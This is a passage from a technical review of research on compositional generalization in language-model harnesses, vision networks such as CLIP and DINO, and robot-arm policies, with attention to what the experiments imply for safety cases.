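In branching tasks, the model must also decide which branch to work on next when two are ready. Single-operation problems don't include that decision, so even a perfect score on every separate operation doesn't guarantee success on the whole task. (A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than the bound suggests.) It is easier to get guarantees about individual steps from performance on whole tasks. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, a model that rarely fails on whole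 tasks must rarely fail on first steps.

A pilot study found the same pattern in a task closer to ordinary use, handling requests by calling software functions. Training on single calls carried over poorly to requests that needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities, while training on several calls helped with both kinds of request. This is early evidence, since the training sets had only 300 examples each.

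### When a task needs an unseen skill

All the tasks so far were new combinations of familiar parts. He and colleagues also gave the model trained on whole tasks some problems with a new part. It had learned to build search trees, which sort single numbers, and now had to build trees that sort points in two dimensions. This requires splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension, which the model had never practised. Its previous training helped only a little, while training directly on the new task helped much more.

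Changing the description of a task had a similar effect. One test described the search tree as a list of patients phoning a clinic to book appointments. The model knew the underlying procedure but had to work out from the story which procedure to use, and its training again brought only a modest improvement. This matters for deployment, where problems rarely come labeled with the known procedure that applies. Someone who listed only the tree operations would call the clinic problem a new combination, or even a familiar task, and overlook the skill of translating the story into those operations.

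The training did carry over when the researchers kept the operations the same and changed only the data, for example by making the trees more lopsided. The trained model consistently outperformed its untrained version, though by varying amounts.

### From long multiplication to harnesses

Long multiplication used to be the standard example of how errors build up. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) noted that anyone who knows the rules can multiply two three-digit numbers, while GPT-4 got only 59% of such problems right. They drew each calculation as a graph of small steps and showed that accuracy fell as the graph grew. They argued that the models succeeded mostly by matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training, and that even a small chance of error at each step makes failure almost certain over enough steps.

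That argument still applies to a network that works without checking itself, as the bound from He and colleagues shows. But people now use these networks differently. Current models are trained extensively in written reasoning, which lets them record intermediate results and correct them. They can also run programs. An agent that needs the product of two long numbers can write one line of code, and the computer then does all the combining without error. The model only has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication and copy the numbers correctly. The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a deployed agent can do today.

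The software that surrounds a model and lets it act in this way is a harness. A common kind adds everything that has happened so far to the model's next prompt. As a task goes on, the prompt gets longer and less like anything in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied an alternative, the Recursive Language Model. Suppose that the task is to count the spam in a file of 5,000 messages:

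1. The harness keeps the file outside the prompt, where the model can look at parts of it.
2. The model writes a short program that divides the file into small batches.
3. The program calls a language model on each batch to label the messages.
4. The program adds up the labels and returns the total.

The file may be far longer than any in training, but each call gets a short, familiar-looking problem. The researchers call such a task "locally in-distribution".

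They trained models with several harnesses on short versions of six tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions followed the training scores closely. A model without a harness often scored higher in training but did much worse on the long versions, so choosing between the two by training score would often have meant picking the wrong one. Models with the recursive harness also transferred strategies between subjects, for example from classifying questions to spotting spam, and from comparing writing styles to comparing mathematics problems.

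This is partly because some tasks have an exact solution in code. For example, a program that follows links through a small network also works on a large one. A simpler harness that could run code but not call further models also did well on those tasks. The recursive harness had the clearest advantage on tasks that require judgement about each item, such as labelling messages. On the labelling task, the researchers found that individual calls were about as accurate in the long test as in training.

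This is recombination in a strong sense, but much of it comes from the program, which combines results by a fixed rule. It works if the parts of the task can be handled separately. Whether one message is spam rarely depends on a message 4,000 lines later, but a contract may grant a permission in clause 3 and withdraw it in clause 90. If the program sends each clause to a separate call, every call can interpret its clause correctly and the final answer can still be wrong. The harness can handle this kind of interaction, described earlier, only if the model writes a program that brings the two clauses together.

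Whether an input is "locally in-distribution" is also hard to establish in advance. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase for inputs that a language model can reasonably respond to, whether or not it trained on anything similar. The term is useful for describing why a harness worked, but to find out whether the harness will work on a new task, a certifier still has to test the individual calls and the way the program joins them.

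### Long tasks and judgement

If errors simply accumulated, agents would be hopeless at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

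If a 20-hour task consisted of 20 independent one-hour pieces, and no failure could be corrected, a model would need about a 96.6% chance of succeeding on each piece to finish the whole task half the time. Agents don't need to be that reliable if they can run tests, find their mistakes and try again. The growth in time horizons is strong evidence that agents can combine more and more familiar operations in long tasks, at least where they get feedback on their mistakes. Some tasks, such as driving around a bend on a wet road, don't allow a second attempt.

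The time horizon is less informative about which parts of a task were new. Nobody has a list of everything in a leading model's training data, so a long software task could be an unfamiliar combination or closely resemble something the model has seen. A 50% success rate is also far below what most safety cases would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that the results would be more sensitive to faulty tasks. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

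Models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

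The rejected designs have two possible explanations, and we can't tell which is right without a list of parts drawn up before the test. The models may have failed to produce a new part, whereas in the long tasks they recombined old ones. Or a new evaluation may be an arrangement of familiar kinds of task and scoring, in which case the models had the parts but did not find a useful arrangement.

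## Recognising familiar shapes, colours and objects in new pairings

Researchers who make their own images can list every part in advance and choose which pairings a network sees. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used this control to test whether a network that had seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side could identify both the car and the angle in an image of a Thunderbird from the side.

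They rendered about 15,000 street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, and kept some of the 25 combinations out of training. They then spread the same number of training images over more and more of the remaining combinations. The networks got somewhat worse at the combinations they had trained on, because each had fewer images, but much better at the held-out ones.

The design of the network also mattered. A single network that identified both the car model and the angle did as well as two separate networks, or slightly better, on familiar combinations. The separate networks did much better on held-out combinations, even when the single network was made twice as wide. Madan and colleagues found that the separate networks developed more neurons that responded to one car model from any angle, or to one angle for any car model. A developer who tested the two designs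 only on familiar combinations would have had no reason to choose the separate networks.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this systematically. They took two factors at a time, such as digit and colour, and gave each factor n values, for n × n possible combinations. Each value appeared in k training combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, the network trained on 8 of the 16 combinations and had to identify both the digit and the colour in images of the other 8. Other properties, such as position, varied freely. The world claim holds here, since changing a digit's colour doesn't change which digit it is.

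The networks did badly on small grids. With n = 3 and k = 2, they scored close to 100% on the six familiar combinations, but on the other three their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78%, to about 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This is probably because the network partly used colour to tell the digits apart. Each digit had appeared in two of the three colours, so in the test its new colour counted as evidence for the other digits. In every dataset, the network still identified at least one factor fairly well, with accuracy falling by only 3% to 17%.

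Uselis and colleagues tested whether more data would help by increasing the number of training images up to fourfold without adding combinations. Accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60–80%. This result is limited because they used k = 1. If every circle is red and every red thing is a circle, a model can't learn which label refers to colour from any number of images. But when the researchers repeated the test with k = 2 on photographs of real objects, extra images of familiar combinations still didn't help.

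Adding combinations did help. The table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations, averaged over the two factors, for ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a vision Transformer, both trained from scratch.

| Images | Combinations seen | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 40 of 100 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 80 of 100 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
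| Abstract shapes | 182 of 196 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Abstract shapes | 182 of 196 | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

Doubling the share of digit combinations used in training, with the same number of images, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 66% to 95%. Doubling the number of images of abstract shapes did not improve the Transformer's accuracy. Even after training on 93% of the shape combinations, ResNet-50 got about one in five labels wrong on the rest. These scores are also generous, because the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the test combinations, which a developer could not do for situations that have yet to occur.

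Networks also improved when each factor had more values and k stayed the same, so greater diversity can help even when the share of combinations seen falls. With k = 2, going from 4 to 10 values cuts that share from 50% to 20%, but a network with ten colours to tell apart has more evidence that colour is a separate property. This resembles the SCAN result in which adding more verbs helped networks generalize to "jump".

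### Adding a colour vector to a shape vector

A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer reads the labels off that list. Uselis and colleagues found that the networks which handled new combinations well had embeddings with a particular structure. An embedding is linearly factored if it is a sum of one vector for each part:

u(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

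Suppose that red is the vector (1, 0), blue is (3, 0), square is (0, 1) and circle is (0, 4), and that colour and shape vectors add, following the additive rule from the road-speed example. A red square is then at (1, 1), a blue square at (3, 1) and a red circle at (1, 4). A classifier trained on these three could learn to label an object blue if its first number is above 2. It would then get the colour of a blue circle right, despite never having seen one, because a blue circle is at (3, 4).

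Suppose the network puts the blue circle at (1.5, 4) instead. The same classifier would label it red. The information about colour is still there, since a boundary at 1.25 would separate both blue objects from both red ones. But only someone who had seen a blue circle would know to put the boundary there.

Real networks showed the same difference between containing information and using it correctly. Uselis and colleagues trained a new classifier on every combination to check whether it could recover the labels from a network's embeddings. They also measured R², the share of variation in the embeddings explained by sums of part vectors, where 1 is a perfect fit.

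| Share of combinations seen in training | Labels recoverable from the embeddings | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | less than 80% | chance | tangled |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | partly factored |
| over 75% | 100% | above 90% on most datasets | strongly factored (R² above 0.8) |

In the middle row, the embeddings contain everything needed to answer correctly, but the network still gets many new combinations wrong. So finding that a network represents both colour and shape does not show that it will name both correctly in a new pairing.

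If the embeddings are perfectly factored, very few combinations are enough. Uselis and colleagues prove that with two combinations per value, a linear classifier can learn to name both factors correctly in all the others. The proof works as follows:

1. Average the embeddings for each of the 2n training combinations, and subtract the overall average.
2. Each result is the sum of an unknown colour vector and an unknown shape vector, which gives 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors.
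3. Solve the equations. (One of them follows from the others, but the centred colour vectors must add up to zero, which makes up for it.)
4. Build a classifier that separates the colour part of any embedding from the shape part.

With 14 values per factor, 28 combinations would be enough to cover all 196. The theorem also assumes that the part vectors point in 2n − 1 independent directions, so that no mixture of colours can be mistaken for a shape.

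The theorem says that two examples of each part are enough for the classifier on top, if the network's embeddings are already factored. It is easy to misread this as a claim about training the whole network. In the experiments, the embeddings became factored only after the networks had trained on more than three quarters of the combinations. The theorem would be most useful if somebody else had already done the training on diverse data, for example by training a general-purpose model on hundreds of millions of images.

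### What DINO and CLIP have learned

Uselis and colleagues tested this possibility on two families of pretrained models. DINO learns from unlabelled images, and OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The researchers kept the models fixed and followed the procedure in the proof, with two combinations per value. If the embeddings had been perfectly factored, the classifiers would have made no mistakes.

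CLIP or DINOv2 scored above 90% on some factors, including colour, digit, orientation and background, but did worse on others. CLIP was best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. On photographs of real objects, every model named the colour almost perfectly but did worse on the shape.

They also trained small neural networks on the models' embeddings, using larger shares of the combinations. These are the accuracies on unseen combinations of the abstract shapes:

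| Pretrained model | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen | 93% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINO, large vision Transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, large vision Transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Pretraining helped, since all these models beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. But they still needed a diverse set of combinations for the new task, and the best of them got 5% of labels wrong after seeing 93% of the grid.

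In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) prove that a model needs factored embeddings in one setting. Each factor has two values, and a linear classifier is trained in the standard way. The classifier must label every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on. Under these conditions, the embeddings must be sums of part vectors. The directions for different factors must also be at right angles, so that changing an object's colour does not shift its embedding towards another shape.

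The requirement for identical probabilities is strict, and a model that only has to give correct answers might not need to meet it. Still, the measurements fit the theory. In versions of CLIP, DINO and a similar model called SigLIP, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained network. Models with higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. A developer could use R² to compare candidate models, although it doesn't show which combinations a model will get wrong.

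The 2026 paper also gives a reason to doubt one assumption of the earlier theorem. It found that four dimensions or fewer captured the part vectors for graded factors such as size or position. Ten sizes would need nine independent directions to satisfy the theorem, so its guarantee would not apply to them even if its other assumptions held.

### How far the test is from the training data

Tests of new combinations can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) propose a scale for this difficulty and apply it to more than 5,000 networks they trained at IBM and ETH Zurich. The scale uses a number c, the fewest factor values that a test image can share with the most similar training combination.

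Suppose the objects vary in size, colour and shape. For a test with c = 2, the researchers remove only the small blue cubes from training. Training still includes small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so it has pairwise coverage of these three factors. For c = 1, they remove every small blue object, every small cube and every blue cube. Small things, blue things and cubes still appear, but no two of these values appear together, so training has only single-value coverage. (In practice, they remove ranges of values rather than one of each.) At c = 0, the test includes new parts.

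A simpler method holds out one pair of factors at a time, which takes a separate training run for each pair. The new method removes all the chosen combinations at once, so each network needs only one run, regardless of the number of factors.

No network could handle new parts, and almost all were perfect when the test contained only familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the six datasets, most networks scored about 100% when they had seen every pair but struggled when they had not. This is good evidence that pairwise coverage helps recognition, but it doesn't show that pairs are enough on the road, where three conditions can interact.

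The next table gives scores at the harder setting, c = 1, for an ordinary ResNet-18 and two designs with built-in structure. The "separate networks" design has one network per factor, as in the work of Madan and colleagues. Camposampiero and colleagues' Attribute Invariant Network has a separate first layer for each factor and shares nearly everything after that.

| Design | Extra parameters | MPI3D (photographs of objects) | I-RAVEN (puzzle shapes) | Cars3D (cars) | CLEVR (rendered objects) |
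|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 6.4–16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate networks | 300–600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

An answer counts as correct only if every factor is right, so these scores are lower than the average accuracy across factors. If a network got each of three factors right 80% of the time, and its errors on them were independent, it would score about 51%.

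Across all six datasets, the Attribute Invariant Network scored about 23 percentage points higher than the ordinary network, with a small increase in size. The built-in structure works because errors in naming the colour can change only the colour layer and the shared layers, so they don't train the shape layer to respond to colour. But someone has to tell the designers what the factors are and label them in every training image. That is feasible for cubes and balls, but for a street scene it is again unclear who would list the parts. Even with a perfect list, the best designs here failed on a quarter to a half of the test images.

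In the IBM and ETH study, pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch. This seems to contradict Uselis and colleagues, but the two studies used pretrained models differently. Camposampiero and colleagues took convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and retrained them on the new task, which can overwrite what they had learned. Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained models unchanged, and got their best results from DINO. Pretraining can help with new combinations, but a developer can't assume the benefit will survive further training.

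### What it takes to guarantee recombination

Experiments like these cannot show that a network will handle every new combination. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) looks for conditions that would guarantee that it will. The paper's example is a program that draws two simple shapes, one of which may partly cover the other. A network is given the position, size, shape and colour of each and has to produce the picture. This is the reverse of recognition, and in some ways easier, because the network is given an exact description of the parts.

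They write the true process as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Here z₁ describes the first part, φ₁ turns that description into an image of the part alone, and C combines the images into one picture. C could add the images together if the shapes never overlapped, but when they can overlap, it has to put the nearer shape on top. In the rainy-night example, the speeds of 70 and 72 km/h came from the same parts with a different C.

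A model that fits the training data perfectly will also be right on every new combination if:

- Training covers every state of every part. In symbols, each z_k takes all the same values in training as in the test. This is single-value coverage, extended to continuous quantities such as position.
- Training shows each part in enough different company to reveal all of it. If one shape always hides the left half of another, the network has no way to learn what that half looks like. In symbols, for each state of part k there must be training examples for which the summed derivatives ∂C/∂φ_k have full rank, so that every detail of the part affects the output somewhere.
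- The model uses the true C, which its designers must therefore know.
- The functions are smooth, and the model's version of each part agrees with the true one at some starting point. (The second half of this is a technical requirement of the proof, and the experiments worked without it.)

The conditions allow interactions, provided that C describes them. One shape covering another is an interaction, but a predictable one.

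In the experiment, the training pictures showed each shape in all its states, but only alongside a few fixed versions of the other shape. An ordinary network reproduced familiar pictures with an R² of 0.948, but its R² over all combinations was −0.500, worse than producing the average picture every time. A network with C built in scored 0.957 on familiar pictures and 0.951 over all combinations. When the researchers removed some positions of one shape from training, the errors appeared exactly at those positions. When they trained only on pictures in which the two shapes overlapped heavily, the score over all combinations fell to 0.589. The conditions are enough to guarantee generalization, but not all of them are necessary, since one network generalized well despite breaking the second.

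The condition that real photographs most clearly break is that the designers know C. Wiedemer and colleagues consider this condition approximately true for scenes made of objects, because near objects cover far ones. But objects also change each other's appearance through light. A red lorry tints the white car beside it, a wet road reflects headlights, and a tree's shadow can make a pedestrian look split in two. Nobody has an exact rule for all these effects that a designer could build into a driving system. Ordinary collections of photographs also break the coverage conditions, though developers can reduce that problem by collecting more varied images.

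The guarantee also requires a perfect fit to the training data, and Wiedemer and colleagues do not determine how much a small training error could grow on new combinations. A safety case therefore could not simply cite the theorem, but it could use the theorem's conditions as a checklist.

### How often CLIP has seen the parts

CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, where nobody controlled the combinations. Two studies from 2025 examined what its success on unusual pairings depends on and reached different conclusions.

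Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched standard test sets for images whose objects had all appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. They then gave CLIP models a caption and checked whether the right image was among the first ten results. The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. What predicted success was the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies:

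average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of their frequencies is 10,000. Doubling either frequency raises that mean by the same factor, but doubling the rare object's frequency takes only 100 more images. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them, and that rare objects limit its performance. They recommend balancing how often different objects appear. They tested only objects, and expect attributes to be harder when a scene contains several things, because a model then has to identify which one is red.

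Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing itself matters too. They measured how much more often two words occur together in captions than they would by chance, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.001%, the ratio is one tenth and the PMI is negative. Because the formula divides by the words' separate frequencies, a low value means the pairing is rare relative to how common each word is.

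They generated 200,000 images of such pairs and asked CLIP to name one of the two objects. Accuracy correlated strongly with PMI (0.97) and was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. An image generator may draw odd pairings badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. On these images the correlation was weaker (0.75), but the gap was still 10 percentage points.

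The two results are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues called an image new if its objects had never all appeared together, so a picture of a dog, a frisbee, a bench and an umbrella could qualify even if CLIP had seen every pair of them. Qu and Xie looked at the pairs themselves. CLIP can evidently recognise objects in combinations it has never seen, but less reliably when the combination is unlikely.

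Bigger models and extra training only partly closed the gap. It was 14.8 points in the smallest model Qu and Xie tested and 13.4 in the largest. Training CLIP on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on new images of that type from 10 points to 1, but barely changed it on the generated images. A developer who tested the fix only on pasted objects would have thought the problem was solved.

The effect also appears in systems built on CLIP. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, answered open questions about images 13–15 points less accurately when the things mentioned rarely occur together. When the right answer to a yes-or-no question was "yes", it was more likely to say so if the things in the question often occur together. LLaVA-1.5 is small by current standards, and the accuracy gap on yes-or-no questions was only 4 points. But a monitor with this bias would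 be most likely to miss unusual hazards, such as a sofa on a motorway.

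## A robot arm trained on some task combinations and tested on the rest

Unlike a vision network, which only has to name what is in a picture, a robot arm changes the scene with each movement and has to make the next one in the changed scene. Wang and colleagues, whose two-container task came up in the first section, also built a simpler test of whether an arm can recombine familiar steps. In their simulation, the arm follows an instruction to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks.

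As in SCAN, the world claim holds by design, because the choice of object never affects which button is right. The researchers trained a Transformer to imitate demonstrations produced by a motion-planning program. The Transformer received two camera views, the gripper's state and the instruction. When the researchers compared training sets with different numbers of tasks, they kept the total number of demonstrations the same, so a set with more tasks had fewer demonstrations of each.

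### Three kinds of shift

Wang and colleagues start with a bound on the generalization gap, which is the policy's average loss in the test minus its average loss in training. The loss measures how far the policy's output is from the demonstrated action, and they assume that it lies between 0 and some maximum M. Let p stand for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in the test. The full instruction is l, one component of it (say, the object) is lᵢ, and the rest is l₋ᵢ. The robot's observations are z and its action is a. Then

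|gap| ≤ M × (marginal shift + instruction-compositional shift + context-action shift)

- The marginal shift is ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖₁. It compares how often each object occurs in training and in the test, and adds up the differences. It ranges from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 2 when training and test have no objects in common. If the test includes a new object, only more data can reduce this term.
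- The instruction-compositional shift is the average of ‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖₁. It makes the same comparison for the containers and buttons that accompany each object.
- The context-action shift is the average of ‖q(z,a | l) − p(z,a | l)‖₁. It compares what the robot observes and should do under the same complete instruction. It would be above zero if, for example, the containers stood in different places in the test.

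The proof expresses each distribution as the product q(lᵢ) × q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) × q(z,a | l) and replaces the test factors with the training factors one at a time. Each replacement adds one term to the bound.

The smallest training set with single-value coverage has four tasks: object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. Each object appears in a quarter of these tasks and a quarter of all 64, so the marginal shift is zero. But object 1 always appears with the same container and button in training, while in the full set it appears equally often with each of the 16 container-button pairs. The second term is therefore (1 − 1/16) + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875, close to its maximum of 2.

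This bound is useful for sorting failures by cause, but a bound of 1.875 × M doesn't rule anything out, because the loss never exceeds M and so the gap can't either.

### Sixteen tasks out of 64

The next table shows how policies did after training on 4, 8 or 16 tasks. All the training sets had single-value coverage.

| Tasks in training | Loss on training tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
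|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

All three policies had nearly the same loss on the training tasks, and the one that almost always failed on new tasks had a slightly lower loss than the others. A developer who looked only at training loss would have had no warning of that failure.

Wang and colleagues counted how many of the three pairs in each unseen task (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training. When the number of training tasks was the same, policies generally succeeded more often on unseen tasks with more familiar pairs. This matches what Camposampiero and colleagues found for image recognition.

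They then chose 16 tasks that included every pair exactly once. One way to build such a set is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, add the object's number to the container's, and use the remainder after dividing by 4 as the button's number. Object 2 and container 3 add up to 5, for example, so they go with button 1. Any two of the numbers determine the third, so no pair can occur twice.

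The policy trained on these 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. A policy trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task policy did better, because it had more examples of each task.

The bound can't explain this success. For the 16-task set, its second term is still 1.5, because each object occurs with only four of the 16 possible pairs of container and button. A better explanation is that the steps don't interact, so a policy that has learned to handle them separately doesn't need training on every combination of the three choices. Wang and colleagues caution that longer tasks may require training on larger combinations than pairs.

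Even the policy trained on every task failed about a fifth of the time, and those failures can't be due to new combinations. The researchers also trained a policy on human demonstrations of nine of 27 tasks. It succeeded on 11.7% of attempts at the training tasks and 13.0% at the others, so there was no generalization gap, but only because it did badly on both.

Another way to fill in the missing combinations is to generate data for them. In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) used 256 simulated tasks built from four robots, four objects, four obstacles and four goals. They trained a generative model on some of the tasks, with a separate encoder for each robot, object, obstacle and goal, and used it to generate training data for the rest. They kept the data for a task if a policy trained on it did well enough in the simulator, and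 then retrained the generative model. After several rounds, they had solved nearly all the held-out tasks. But the method requires trying the unseen combinations, which is much easier in a simulator than on a road.

### Familiar skills, wrong object

The policy trained on only four tasks did those tasks well but succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the others. Wang and colleagues then briefly trained it further on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Success on the other tasks rose to 54.7%, while a policy trained from scratch with the same total budget did much worse. They conclude that the original policy had already learned the skills, but not how to select them when the instruction was a new combination.

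This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't settle it. After the extra training, each task had one demonstration, so 54.7% no longer strictly measures recombination. The new demonstrations showed the arm moving from each container to each button, so they may have taught some movements as well as how to select them. The extra training also made the policy worse at its original four tasks.

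Wang and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of their study: it covers only a few tasks, and it doesn't include any pretrained robot models. Later papers tested vision-language-action models, which start from a model pretrained on images and text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, split the chance of success at each step into two parts:

P(success) = P(reaching the right object) × P(success, given that the arm has reached it)

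In one simulated test, researchers moved the gripper close to the right object and then handed control back to the policy. It grasped the object in 95.8% of trials on recombined tasks, compared with 64.5% without this help. This is better evidence that the policy already had the grasping skill, because it had no extra training.

A model fine-tuned for a real arm succeeded in 43 of 50 trials on the pairings of object and destination it had trained on, but only 7 of 80 on new pairings. With a guidance system that located the right object and destination and steered the arm towards them, it succeeded in 73 of 80 trials on new pairings.

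Training data can teach a policy to put an object in the wrong place. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to put coloured cubes on coloured plates, using only demonstrations in which the cube and plate were the same colour. A policy could fit all of these demonstrations by matching the colours and ignoring the plate named in the instruction. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching pairs and 9 of 60 with other pairs. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, for example, it put the cube on the blue plate.

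Yang and colleagues improved the second result to 43 of 60 without collecting new demonstrations. They paired existing images with new instructions, such as "blue cube, green plate", and trained the policy's response on demonstrations of the required step from other tasks. The policy could then no longer choose its actions from the image alone.

But a robot can choose the right skills and still fail to complete a task. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, trained on 50 separate skills, on 19 new two-step tasks. They gave each model the right instruction for each step and told it exactly when to switch, but the best model completed both steps in only 19.7% of trials. The second skill had to start from wherever the first had left the arm and the objects, whereas in training it had always begun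 from a standard position. Testing each skill from its standard position would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers trained one policy to start its skills from a wider range of positions, its success rate rose from 2.6% to 18.2%.

### When the first step depends on a later one

Showing a policy only the current step can stop it from learning false links between steps. A separate planner directs the arm to pick up the cup, then to use the red container, then to press the green button. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, this removes the instruction-compositional shift from the bound. In tests with a perfect planner instead of a real one, the method worked well on the 64 tasks, even with few of them in training.

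The same design can't solve the two-container task, where the instruction names both objects but only the second container. Suppose there are four containers, A to D:

1. During the first placement, a policy that receives only the current step knows the scene and the name of the first object.
2. Take four instructions that are identical except that the second container is A, B, C or D. If the scene is the same, the policy's input is the same for all four.
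3. Its probabilities of choosing each container, P(A) to P(D), must therefore also be the same for all four.
4. It breaks the rule with probability P(A) under the first instruction, P(B) under the second, and so on. If it always uses one of the four containers, its average rate of violations is (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)) / 4 = 1/4.

More training data may change which container the policy chooses most often, but the average stays at 25% because the information the policy needs is missing from its input.

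A policy that receives the full instruction can learn the rule if the training data cover the right pairings of the first object with the second container. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks fixed and varied how many of these pairings they included. With fewer pairings, policies succeeded less often on unseen tasks and put both objects in the same container more often. They did better on the training tasks, however, because there were more demonstrations of each pairing. A developer who tested only on the training tasks would therefore have chosen the data that led to more violations in new situations.

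A planner could solve the problem by passing the rule to the arm, for example by telling it to use any container except B. But the planner's designers would first have to know that the two steps are connected. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume in their training method that later parts of an instruction don't change what the arm should do now. In this task, the method could therefore train the arm to use the forbidden container. If a demonstration put the first object in A and the second in B, the method might change the second container to A but keep the same action for the first object, so that both objects would go in A.

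### Forks, table heights and lamps

The idea of choosing robot data to exploit recombination goes back at least to Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They taught a real robot to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen. They varied the fork's type and position, the container's type, and the table's height and surface, with four values for each. Covering every combination would have taken 1,024 set-ups, but starting from one basic set-up and changing one factor at a time took 16.

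They then tested the robot with two factors changed at once. The training data included the basic set-up and each change separately, but not both together, so this is a real case of the first section's example of a wet road at night.

| Training data | Successes with two factors changed |
|---|---|
| 16 varied set-ups, plus an earlier robot dataset | 59 of 90 |
| 16 varied set-ups only | 28 of 90 |
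| Basic set-up only, plus the earlier dataset | 22 of 90 |

The robot needed both the varied set-ups and BridgeData V2, the large earlier dataset of demonstrations. Even then, the result depended on which factors changed. The best policy succeeded in 8 of 9 trials when the fork's type and position changed, but only 2 of 9 when its position and the table's height changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that the second pair is harder because both factors alter the grasping motion, so the robot needs a grasp it has never performed. The gripper's target still seems to follow from the parts, since one change moves it across the table and the other up or down. If so, this is mainly a failure of the learning claim.

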